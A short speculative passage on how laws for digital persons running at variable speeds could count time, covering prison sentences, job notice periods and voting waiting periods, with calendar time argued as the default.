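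If the law counted only calendar time, a prisoner could slow down and experience little of her sentence, or a cruel jailer could speed her up and make it feel like millennia. If it counted only experienced time, a thief running fast could serve ten years and be released within a week. Prison is meant to protect the public as well as to punish, and the public would be protected for only that week. A judge could limit how much imprisonment Nora experiences, fix her running speed, and separately bar her from handling clients' money for ten calendar years.

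Notice periods give people time to find another job. If the firm could count experienced time, it could run Nora at a thousand times normal speed, and a month's notice would end after about 43 minutes, before a human employer had read her application. Calendar time is the safer default, as long as she can choose her own speed while she looks. It also helps fast workers with debts, because they have more working time to pay off a loan that charges interest by the calendar year.

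Waiting periods for votes would have to run on calendar time too. Otherwise, a new copy running at a thousand times normal speed would complete the 18-year wait for a full vote in less than a week.
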